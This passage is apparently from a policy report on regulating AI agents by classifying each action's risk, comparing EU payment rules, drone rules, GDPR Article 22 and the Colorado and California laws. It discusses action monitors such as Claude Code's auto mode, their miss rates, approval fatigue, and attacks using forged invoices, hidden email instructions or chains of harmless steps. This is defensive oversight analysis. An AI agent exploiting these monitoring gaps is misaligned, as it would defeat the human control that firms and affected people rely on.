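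Banks and other services could set separate limits for agents, but they would first have to recognise which users are agents. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers that let a website verify them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm their source. If an agent uses an employee's login and looks like an ordinary browser, the bank may apply the employee's limits to it.

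Some agents need a browser with access to both harmless and dangerous functions. An agent that collects bank statements may have to log in to an account from which it could also transfer money. If the bank offers no read-only login, the firm can prevent a transfer only by checking what the agent is about to click.

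## Duties triggered by each action

A firm that has to let an agent log in to a bank account but wants to prevent it from transferring money needs action-level classification. Each action, or type of action, has its own risk class, which determines the checks it needs. Reading a bank statement and transferring money fall into different classes, even if the agent does both in the same browser. A law that classified risk by action would have to define the types of action and the checks for each, and the agent's software would have to apply them at runtime.

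### From a proposed action to a decision

Suppose configuration D, which checks and pays invoices, generates a request to pay €1,400 to a supplier of office chairs. The software between the model and the payment service holds the request and goes through five steps before any money moves:

1. It records the proposed action with its content, including the amount and the account number.
2. It matches the action to a type on a list, in this case "pay an invoice".
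3. It looks up the risk class and legal tags of that type. The class might be "medium", and a tag might show that data protection law applies because invoices often name a person.
4. It adjusts the class to the facts of the case. If the account number differs from the one on the supplier's last invoice, the class rises to "high".
5. It applies the outcome for that class. The payment goes through, goes through with an entry in the log, waits for a person's approval, or fails.

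*AgentTrust* (2026) describes software of this kind, with five risk levels from "none" to "critical" and four outcomes: allow, warn, block and review. The software sorts actions by technical type, such as reading a file, running a command or calling another program. Paying an invoice and looking up an exchange rate could both count as calling another program, so a law would need a list of actions much closer to what people do at work.

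For the fourth step, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests weighing what the action does, what it affects, whether untrusted text may have influenced it, who delegated the task, and whether the agent is behaving unusually. But a risk score should not replace fixed prohibitions. If a firm forbids sending personal data to outsiders without approval, a low score must not exempt a message from that rule.

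A similar system is already in wide use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, can work without asking its user about every step. The agent may always read and search files. It may also edit files in the user's project, because the user can review those changes later. A separate language model checks most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, before they take effect. This model receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to allow something dangerous. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed.

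Auto mode shows that software can check actions one by one at large scale. But its rules cover damage, data leaks and exceeding the user's instructions, and it doesn't attach legal tags to actions.

### Field, process, decision type and single action

Nannini and colleagues propose a list of action types with four levels, which they call domain, process, decision type and action instance. Applied to two configurations of the office assistant, it might look like this:

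| Level | Configuration D | Configuration C |
|---|---|---|
| Field (domain) | Finance | Employment |
| Process | Paying suppliers | Recruitment |
| Decision type | Paying an invoice | Ranking candidates |
| Single action | Paying €1,400 for office chairs | Mailing the manager a ranking of 40 applicants |

A single action inherits its legal tags, its risk profile and the people responsible for it from the levels above, unless a lower level contains an exception, so the firm doesn't have to assess every payment from scratch. The software then combines these with live data, such as the model's confidence and the characteristics of the person affected. If an agent gives a customer a credit score close to the cut-off, for example, the case needs closer oversight than a clear one.

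Individual actions matter because one type of decision can include actions with very different risks. Nannini and colleagues criticise the rule "all financial actions require approval" for treating a small routine payment like a large one that might breach sanctions. The rule slows down the small payment and does too little about the large one.

They also distinguish permission from authority. Software that only blocks forbidden actions does not determine who in the firm may decide on the rest, and in April 2026 they knew of no product that did this for individual actions. In their design, the responsible person decides on each request while the agent continues any work that does not depend on the answer. For example, D could check the next ten invoices while the one for the chairs waited.

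The legal tags would come from a table in which Nannini and colleagues link examples of agents' work to eight EU laws besides the AI Act:

| Example | Law | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A customer service agent looks up an order and emails a confirmation | General Data Protection Regulation | Have a legal basis for using the data and keep no more than necessary |
| A smart-home agent compiles a report on energy use | Data Act | Give the user access to the data |
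| A moderation agent demotes a post | Digital Services Act | Give reasons for the decision |
| A company sells a coding agent as software with a network connection | Cyber Resilience Act | Design it securely and report vulnerabilities |
| A financial agent recommends a sale based on outdated data | Product Liability Directive | Pay for the damage even without fault |
| A clinical agent suggests a ranked list of diagnoses | Medical Device Regulation | Have the product assessed as a medical device |
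| An agent repairs faults in an energy company's control system | NIS2, a cybersecurity directive | Manage cyber risks and report incidents within 24 hours |
| An agent platform runs a marketplace for users' data | Data Governance Act | Notify the authorities and stay neutral |

They conclude that an agent's external effects always determine which law applies. The table only partly supports this. Demoting a post triggers a duty each time, but the Cyber Resilience Act applies because of how the company sells the agent, NIS2 because the customer runs an energy network, and the medical rules because of the product's intended purpose. Software that receives only a tool call cannot determine these facts, so someone has to enter them in advance for each field or process. The liability example is also doubtful because that directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data but not purely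 financial loss.

### Two formulas for an action's risk

Some published schemes calculate a number instead of looking up a class. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, use a weighted average:

risk = 100 × Σ<sub>d</sub> u<sub>d</sub> (Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c|d</sub> s<sub>c,d</sub>) ÷ Σ<sub>d</sub> u<sub>d</sub>

Here *d* stands for a dimension of risk, such as privacy or reversibility, and *c* for a circumstance, such as an unfamiliar website. The rating *s* ranges from 0 to 1 and shows how risky the action is on that dimension in that circumstance. The weights *p* and *u* reflect the importance of each circumstance and each dimension. Under the sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 runs automatically, one between 30 and 60 needs safeguards, and one above 60 goes to a person. In one example, submitting a sign-up form on an untrusted website scores 58, so the agent must first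 confirm the email address with the user and verify the user's identity.

An average can hide a serious risk. An action rated 1, the maximum, for privacy and 0.1 on four other equally weighted dimensions scores 28 and runs automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread across the dimensions, and recommend a targeted review if the average is low but one rating stands out. A law that adopted only the average and the thresholds would omit this safeguard.

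Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, want to put a price on insurance against agents' mistakes. Their formula multiplies everything by irreversibility:

risk = a × (w<sub>1</sub>b + w<sub>2</sub>u + w<sub>3</sub>t + w<sub>4</sub>c)

The factor *a* measures irreversibility and is zero for read-only actions. The separately weighted terms in brackets measure how much the action can affect (*b*, converted to a common scale), how uncertain its result is (*u*), how late in the task it comes (*t*) and how clearly one can attribute the result to it (*c*).

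The rules behind this score can be inspected, but its predictions are only modestly accurate. Across 5,000 runs of coding agents, it reached 0.637 on a measure of how well it ranked danger, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the sequence of tool calls reached only 0.676, so the problem may be hard for any method. When Xu and colleagues removed one factor at a time, removing irreversibility changed the ranking most.

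Under this formula, reading scores zero whatever the agent reads. That makes sense for an insurer, because reading a file does not by itself cause a loss that a customer can claim, but it makes less sense for a law that protects people's rights. Retrieving patients' medical records had a high risk rating in Anthropic's study of tool calls, but here it would score the same as looking up an exchange rate.

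### What Article 14 supports

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, provides some legal support for graded checks. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output in any particular situation and stop it.

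Nannini and colleagues apply this standard to each action. If the provider concludes in its risk assessment that an action is acceptable without prior approval, the agent may carry it out alone. If the action is irreversible or affects fundamental rights, and the remaining risk is unacceptable, a person must be able to intervene before the agent acts. They infer that a provider cannot set one fixed boundary between automatic and supervised actions for the whole system.

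Requiring a person to approve every action would not be a good solution either. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that this is unworkable, because a fleet of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review. They think a wider set of rules should include approval as one step, used when it is useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also rejects approval of every action and recommends that people intervene at defined points, depending on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

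Graded checks are therefore a sensible way to comply with Article 14, but its wording does not require them. The measures must suit the risks of the system, and the article does not mention the risks of each action. A provider of C could probably comply by having a manager review every ranking, without any scoring. Most of the article also concerns what people must be able to do, and does not oblige them to approve anything in advance.

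Paragraph 5 is the exception because it applies to a single decision before that decision takes effect, much as a rule on actions would. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this duty for police, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate. Lawmakers could write similar rules for other decisions, but so far this is the only one in the article.

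Stopping an agent is of limited use once it has acted. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop button that brings a system to a "safe state", but *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) points out that an agent that places orders or makes payments may have no such state to return to. The paper also objects that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when controlling agents requires technical tools such as logging and anomaly detection.

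*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people set limits and points of intervention in advance, since they cannot react to everything an agent does. It finds this compatible with Article 14 but leaves open who would be responsible for it. The provider designs the oversight measures, while according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the deployer's only explicit oversight duty is to assign competent people. A limit such as a payment threshold depends on the customer's business, so the deployer would often have to choose it, using controls that the provider built.

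Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so it applies to C but not to D, even though D could do more damage with a single payment.

### The reviewer's working day

Whether approval is practical depends on the number of requests. Suppose a larger firm's version of D takes 2,000 actions a day, most of them reading mail and looking up orders. The software scores each action and sends those above a threshold to an employee, who needs two minutes for each. Approving all 2,000 would take nearly 67 hours a day, the work of more than eight people.

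The firm can choose a threshold that only a small share of actions exceed. A share of 1%, or 20 actions a day, seems realistic, as 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of tool calls appeared irreversible. But the software will also make mistakes and send the employee some harmless actions from below the threshold. With *n* actions a day, a share *s* above the threshold and a false-alarm rate *f*, the number of requests is

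n × (s + (1 − s) × f)

The false-alarm rates in the following table come from Anthropic, which tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower check of the flagged actions, with written reasoning, reduced the rate to 0.4%. The table assumes the software finds every action above the threshold.

| Actions above the threshold per day | Reviewer's time with no false alarms | With 0.4% false alarms | With 8.5% false alarms |
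|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.1%) | 4 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 hours 44 minutes |
| 20 (1%) | 40 minutes | 56 minutes | 6 hours 17 minutes |
| 100 (5%) | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 hours 35 minutes | 8 hours 43 minutes |

With a poor filter, raising the threshold barely reduces the employee's workload. If only two actions a day need approval instead of 20, the employee saves about half an hour but still has to deal with about 170 false alarms. With the better check, the workload depends almost entirely on the threshold.

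The false-alarm rate depends partly on what a rule is about. Software can apply a rule on amounts or permitted account numbers with almost no errors. Rules on the content of an email, such as whether it reveals a business secret, require judgement and will cause many more false alarms.

Reducing false alarms also means missing more dangerous actions. The fast filter missed 6.6% of them and the full check missed 17%, although that test used only 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

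The firm could set its threshold by comparing costs. In the insurance model of Xu and colleagues, a review pays off if the expected loss it prevents is at least as large as its cost. Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong and the money would be lost, a check takes two minutes of the employee's time at a cost of €1.50, and the employee notices half of the errors. Checking is then worthwhile for payments of €1,500 or more. This method works for a firm's own money, but it can't be used to set a threshold when the harm falls on a job applicant.

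### How carefully people review requests

Assuming that the employee notices half of the errors may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

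In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. They come from a company that was about to make auto mode the default, and the testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. An accountant who compares an invoice with a purchase order may well be more attentive than a programmer who wants to get on with the work. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the decline over a session, which also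 fits reports from real users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do.

If a tired employee noticed only 13.6% of wrong payments, checking would be worthwhile for the firm only for payments of about €5,500 or more.

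Unnecessary approval requests can also make a filter that misses more attacks the safer choice. Suppose 20 actions a day need approval and one of them is a payment on a forged invoice. With the full check, the employee sees fewer than 30 requests that day. The check flags the forged payment 83% of the time, and the employee refuses it 17% of the time when it is flagged, so together they stop about 14% of such payments. The fast filter flags 93% but produces nearly 190 requests a day. If the employee refuses only 5% of dangerous requests after the fiftieth, the filter and the employee together stop about 5% of the forged invoices that arrive after that point. This illustration is rough because it applies error rates from programming to invoices, but it shows that unnecessary requests make the necessary ones less effective.

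The content of approval requests matters as well as their number. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends showing the exact operation, its recipient, the data involved and the sources that influenced it, and letting the person approve once, narrow the action, edit it or refuse. For D, a useful request would show the old and new account numbers side by side. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products in use show only a raw command on a single line. Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, which fits the finding that people read plans more critically. But a person who approves a plan to "pay this week's invoices" can't spot the forged invoice, because it isn't in the plan yet.

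Asking for approval less often has its own risk. In a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a policy of asking only about amounts and new payees let attacks succeed in 31% of all sessions. In 25% of all sessions, they succeeded through actions that the policy allowed without approval. The results depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting losses.

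Approval fatigue also undermines a popular way to reduce the number of requests. Satta Chiris and Mishra would let an agent submit low-risk sign-up forms alone once its user had consistently approved them. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving instead of growing trust. Under such a rule, an employee who approves requests without reading them would give the agent more freedom, so a firm should relax its checks only after examining the results of earlier actions, for example by comparing a sample of D's payments with the purchase orders.

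The AI Act only partly addresses this problem. Under Article 14, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the focus on providers because it does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause overreliance. An employee who is aware of automation bias may still lack the time to check each request carefully if there are 190 to get through in a day.

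### The four configurations

A law on actions could apply the following checks to the office assistant if its list of types covered reading, sending and paying but did not mention recruitment:

| Configuration | Action | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read a supplier's email | Runs |
| B | Send a supplier a new delivery date | Runs with a log entry, or waits if the recipient is new |
| C | Open applicant records | Runs with a log entry |
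| C | Mail the manager a ranked list | Runs with a log entry |
| D | Pay an invoice | Runs if it is small and the account is known, otherwise waits |

This works well for B and D. B can message a familiar supplier without delay, but needs approval to send the firm's price list to a stranger. The rule of 2, by contrast, treats all of B's messages alike. D has no high-risk duties under the AI Act, but now has a check on the action that makes it dangerous. That check applies whether the provider sells D for accounting or for all office work.

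The method fails for C. Opening the records counts as reading, which scores zero in Xu and colleagues' formula. The email to the manager stays inside the firm and looks like any other internal message. Asking someone to approve the email would not help much, because they would check whether the list may go to the manager, not whether the ranking is fair.

The lawmakers could add "ranking job applicants" to the list of types and require, for example, that a person review the applications as well as the list. But ranking applicants is technically the same operation as ranking suppliers' offers. It is more sensitive because it decides who gets a job, so the new type depends on intended purpose, which action-level classification was supposed to make unnecessary. The scheme of Nannini and colleagues includes purpose from the start, in its two upper levels, the field and the process. *AURA* could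 also give the ranking a high score for unfairness if its software recognised that the list was about job applicants.

Purpose determines the class of a single action here, whereas in the AI Act it determines the class of the whole system. The agent's other actions keep their own classes. An employer who asked a general assistant to rank job applicants would have high-risk duties for that task, but a florist who used the same assistant to order roses would have none. Nobody would need to decide before the sale whether the whole product was high-risk.

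The drawback is that the software has to recognise the purpose at runtime. This is easy if the manager asks for a ranking of applicants and harder if the manager pastes in the applicants' letters without saying what the letters are. It is harder still if C shows the ranking on the manager's screen instead of mailing it, because the last tool call is then the one that opens the records, and the software has no later action to check. To cover this case, the law would have to treat the agent's text as an action too, or classify the system by its purpose after all.

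## Existing laws that regulate acts: payments, drones and automated decisions

Laws that classify acts are older than AI agents. EU payment law determines for each payment whether the customer must prove their identity, aviation law classifies drone flights, and data protection law gives people rights against certain automated decisions. Payments are the easiest of these to regulate individually. There are few kinds of payment, fraud losses can be measured in euros, and a bank can refuse a suspicious transfer, but only some of an agent's actions share these features.

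### Confirming a payment

A bank or other payment firm in the EU must normally check a customer's identity when the customer logs in to a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. The customer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details.

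When a customer confirms an online payment, the resulting code works only for that amount and payee. A customer can also confirm several payments together, and the code then works only for a fixed total and named payees. A similar rule would help when configuration D, the office assistant that pays invoices, asks an employee to approve a whole plan, because the plan would have to state the total and the payees.

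Confirming every small purchase would be tedious, so the regulation lets payment firms skip the check for some of them:

- **Contactless payments in shops** are exempt up to €50 each, as long as earlier ones since the last check add up to no more than €150 or number no more than five.
- **Online and other remote payments** are exempt up to €30 each, with corresponding limits of €100 or five payments.

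A payment firm has to observe only one of the two cumulative limits. Suppose a design studio has just confirmed its identity for another purchase and now buys stock photographs online for €25 each.

| Photograph | If the bank limits the total to €100 | If the bank limits the number to five |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | No check | No check |
| 6th | Check, because earlier purchases total €125 | No check, because there were only five earlier purchases |
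| 7th | No check, because the total restarted after the 6th | Check, because there were six earlier purchases |

Read literally, both limits count only earlier payments, so a thief could spend up to €130 under the limit on the total, or €180 under the limit on the number of payments, before having to pass a check. The wording also leaves unclear whether the limits apply to an account as a whole or to each person authorised to use it, and whether card payments and transfers count separately. One bank asked the European Banking Authority both questions. If the limits apply to each authorised person, a firm with ten purchasing agents might have ten separate allowances.

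Few invoices are under €30, so other exemptions matter more for D. A customer can confirm a payee once, add it to a list of trusted recipients and then pay it without further checks. Companies may also skip these checks when they use dedicated corporate payment systems, if the authorities are satisfied that the systems are equally secure.

D is therefore already subject to a rule on single actions, even though it has no high-risk duties under the AI Act. If a forged invoice leads D to enter a new account number in the firm's ordinary online bank, the bank will normally ask for confirmation. But the check only establishes who is paying, so an employee who believes the invoice will confirm the payment. An agent with access to both the password and the codes sent to the employee's phone could pass the check by itself.

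### An exemption that depends on the fraud rate

Article 18 of the regulation exempts larger remote payments if the payment firm has a low fraud rate. The firm divides the value of fraudulent remote payments over 90 days by the value of all remote payments of the same type. The lower the result, the higher the amount it can let through without a check:

| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate for cards | Maximum fraud rate for transfers |
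|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The firm must also analyse each payment in real time, and it can't use the exemption if it finds, for example, unusual spending, malware or a payer in an abnormal location.

Suppose a firm handles €200 million of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €100,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it may exempt payments of up to €250. If fraud doubles to 0.1%, the firm must report this to the authorities immediately, and after two consecutive quarters above 0.06% it must stop exempting payments between €100 and €250. A customer who could previously buy a €180 coat without a check then has to confirm the same purchase because the firm's fraud rate has risen. The firm regains the higher limit after one quarter at or below the permitted rate. Auditors examine its method and figures every year.

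This rule classifies each payment, but the whole system's record determines how lenient it is. A law on agents could work similarly. D might pay invoices of up to €250 without approval as long as its error rate stayed low, and lose this freedom after two quarters with too many errors. A low error rate would be a much better reason to relax the checks than an employee's habit of approving every request.

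Somebody would have to count the errors. Payment firms learn about fraud because customers notice missing money and complain, and an accountant would probably discover most of D's overpayments eventually. But if D paid one invoice in 10,000 wrongly, a firm with 50 invoices a week would see an error only about once in four years. The company that sells D would have to combine results from many customers, as a bank does. For configuration C, which ranks job applicants, there may be no usable error rate, since rejected applicants rarely find out whether the ranking was unfair.

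### The new payment rules

The EU is replacing its payment laws with a regulation and a directive. The Council of the EU adopted its position on both by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The regulation's rules will apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor (*Ue*). The existing thresholds should therefore remain in force until at least spring 2028. What happens to them afterwards will depend on new technical standards, most of which are due 12 to 18 months after the law enters into force (PwC Legal, 2026).

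According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the regulation specifies more precisely when customers must confirm their identity, including for payments that a merchant starts. It also gives customers a right to a refund, under certain conditions, if a fraudster impersonates their payment firm. *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*, in RegTech Analyst, reports that payment firms will have to offer spending limits and refuse a transfer if the payee's name does not match the account. A firm without robust fraud prevention will have to cover its customers' losses.

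The name check could help D more than another request for approval. If a forged invoice combined a real supplier's name with a fraudster's account number, the bank would refuse the transfer even if D and the employee had both believed the invoice. The bank can do this because every transfer has to pass through it. Most of an agent's other actions, such as deleting files on the firm's own computers, do not pass through an institution that could block them.

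### Drone flights

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947 divides drone flights into three categories. Flights in the open category need no prior authorisation. Those in the specific category normally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, although a declaration is enough for some standard types of flight. The certified category resembles ordinary aviation and requires a certified aircraft, a certified operator and, where applicable, a licensed pilot.

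A flight belongs to the open category only if the drone weighs less than 25 kg, normally stays within the pilot's sight and no more than 120 metres above the ground, keeps a safe distance from people and does not fly over crowds. The drone may not carry dangerous goods or drop anything. The same two-kilogram camera drone can therefore fall in the open category when it photographs a roof and need an authorisation when it inspects a power line several kilometres away. The certified category includes flights that carry passengers, and those that carry dangerous goods if an accident could put other people at high risk.

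Unlike the AI Act, the drone rules do not depend on the purpose a product is sold for. A hobbyist and a surveying company follow the same rules if they make the same flight. The product still matters, because a drone's weight and technical class determine how close to people it may fly in the open category. The rules therefore combine a product check before sale with limits on each type of flight.

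An authorisation can cover a single operation or a series at specified times or places. Authorities could authorise agents' actions in the same way. A firm that wanted D to pay accounts not on its supplier list could describe the task, the maximum amount and the safeguards, and receive permission for that type of action.

This works for drones because a few physical quantities largely determine the danger, and the pilot can check most of them before take-off. Some of an agent's actions have similar quantities, such as the amount of a payment or the number of files to delete. An email has no such quantity, so whether it is dangerous depends on its content and context.

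In the open category, which has the lightest rules, authorities rely on the drone's pilot instead of watching each flight. Some drones help by warning the pilot about restricted areas. The pilot must be able to keep control of the drone except when the connection is lost, so a fully autonomous flight needs an authorisation. An AI agent is more like an autonomous drone, because it often chooses its next action without anyone watching. By analogy, an agent would leave the category with the lightest rules as soon as nobody could intervene in time, even if each of its actions looked harmless.

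### Which step counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

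The article regulates a decision regardless of what software produced it, but a decision may involve several steps. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

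The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the facts before the court, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had little protection, because SCHUFA could have said it had decided nothing and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had not made.

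This reasoning helps with configuration C, whose ranking does not appear in a list of tool calls. Suppose C ranks 40 applicants on the manager's screen and the manager always interviews the first five. The ranking then probably counts as the decision on the other 35, even though C has not sent a message or rejected anyone. The SCHUFA case concerned two separate companies, but it would be odd if an employer could avoid Article 22 by calculating the ranking itself.

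The ruling does not specify how heavily someone must rely on a score. A manager who reads all 40 applications and often departs from C's ranking is probably making the decision, whereas one who glances at the list and agrees is not. Human involvement can therefore take a decision outside Article 22, but it does not change C's risk class under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act.

Article 22 applies to any automated decision with serious enough effects, so it needs no list of action types. But it is far less precise than the payment rules, and there is no intermediary, like the bank in a payment, to stop an unlawful decision. Job applicants have to suspect that software rejected them before they can complain. This is a serious weakness with agents, because even the employer may not know which of an agent's intermediate results decided the outcome.

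### Consequential decisions in Colorado

Colorado has moved from classifying systems to classifying decisions. Its 2024 AI law would have regulated "high-risk" systems, much as the AI Act does. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of that law in April 2026, before it was due to take effect (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May, the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new law also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, 2026, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*). Colorado could have kept that duty and applied it to decisions, so the change of method alone does not explain the lighter burden.

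The law covers a "decision, determination, or action" about a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. It excludes routine scheduling and the mere communication of decisions, so it covers an agent's decision to reject an applicant but not the email telling the applicant about it.

C falls under the law if its ranking "materially influences" who gets the job. A and B fall outside it as long as they deal only with suppliers. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, counts transmitting funds as a financial service. D would still fall outside the law because paying a supplier's invoice is not a decision about a person's access to that service.

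The employer must tell applicants that it uses such technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. It must explain a rejection, and the software's role in it, within 30 days. Rejected applicants can correct false data and ask for a human review, which the employer must offer as far as is "commercially reasonable". An accountancy firm could meet these duties much more easily than the AI Act's duties for providers.

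The law still considers intended purpose. It exempts software that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy prohibits using it for them. A provider of a general assistant could rely on this exemption. But if a manager asked the assistant to rank job applicants, the manager would intend it for a consequential decision, and the employer would arguably lose the exemption.

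As in the SCHUFA case, the main dispute is about which step counts. The law firm Seyfarth called "materially influences" the most important unresolved issue in the August draft. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered a strict test, under which an output counts as a material influence unless its effect was trivial, and a lenient one, under which it may not count if independent information played a significantly larger role. Both tests presume influence if the decision-maker saw the output beforehand and the outcome matches it, but the employer can rebut this with evidence. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) expected the lenient test to make it easier to avoid being covered by the law.

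According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, the department chose the lenient test in October. Crenshaw still objects to the presumption because it applies even to a careful reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. This is a fair point, but the reviewer can show what else they examined, whereas an applicant could hardly prove what went on in the reviewer's mind. If the manager reads only C's top five applications and hires one of those applicants, the employer may be able to rebut the presumption for the other four, but not for the 35 whose applications nobody read.

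For the same reason, a proposal from SIFMA (2026), a securities industry association, seems too broad. Under it, automated sorting for human review would not count as influence. That is reasonable if a person eventually reviews every application, but not if the sorting determines which ones a person sees.

The lenders' association AFSA (2026) asked the department to accept fixed rules, such as a minimum credit score, as evidence that the software did not materially influence a decision. Crenshaw reports that the October draft recognises consistently applied cut-offs. If that includes cut-offs based on an automated score, Colorado would exempt the situation that the Court of Justice covered in the SCHUFA case, where a low score almost always meant a refusal. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, have asked for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt the final version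 by 1 January 2027.

### Significant decisions in California

California's rules for businesses also take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They cover "significant decisions" in much the same fields, except insurance and government services, but only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply to a decision if a person understands the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

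Where the rules apply, a business must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. An exception covers software that only assesses whether applicants can do a job and does so without unlawful discrimination, so many job applicants may have neither option. Small businesses are often exempt altogether, whereas Colorado's law has no such exemption.

The same ranking by C can therefore fall under one law and outside another:

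| Law | When it covers C's ranking |
|---|---|
| AI Act, under the Commission's draft guidelines | Whenever the provider intends C for recruitment |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably if the employer draws strongly on the ranking |
| Colorado | If the ranking is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| California | If no person properly reviews it before the decision |

In both states, employers can work out their duties from the fact that they are hiring. Checking agents at runtime is harder because software has to recognise from a tool call that an agent is ranking applicants. However, much of the protection in these states comes only after a rejection. An applicant may still get a second chance when a person reconsiders the case, but an explanation within 30 days would be of little use to a firm whose agent had already paid a forged invoice.

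## Harm that no single action shows

The rules on payments, drone flights and hiring decisions mostly apply to an identifiable act, such as a transfer, a flight or a rejection. Some harm doesn't come from any single act, which is the best argument against judging an agent's actions one by one. An agent can cause damage through steps that are each acceptable, or put a group of people at a disadvantage that shows only across many decisions. Several agents can also produce a result together that none would have produced alone.

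### Small errors over a long task

Even an accurate check on each action becomes unreliable over a long task. Suppose configuration B, the mail assistant, needs 20 actions to settle a delivery date, and at each action there is a 1% chance that the software wrongly rates it safe. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the task is

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 18%

If software has a 1% chance of making an error on each action, and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a task with 100 actions. To reduce that chance to 1% for a task with 20 actions, the software could make an error in only about one action in 2,000.

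The errors are probably not independent, since software that overlooks a hidden instruction in one email is likely to overlook a similar one in the next. If they aren't, the chance of at least one error in 20 actions could be anywhere from 1%, if the errors always occur together, to 20%, if they never do.

This calculation is a reason to improve the checks rather than abandon them, because a better filter would lower the 1%. But a more accurate filter doesn't help if each step really is harmless on its own.

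### Harmless steps that add up to a leak

Suppose a supplier asks B why an order was so small. B searches old mail, finds the firm's internal price calculation and uses it to write a helpful reply. B is allowed to read the mailbox and to write to this supplier, but the two steps together reveal a business secret. Kaptein and colleagues describe the same pattern in an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. They point out that a content filter can find a social security number in the email but cannot tell that the agent read confidential files beforehand.

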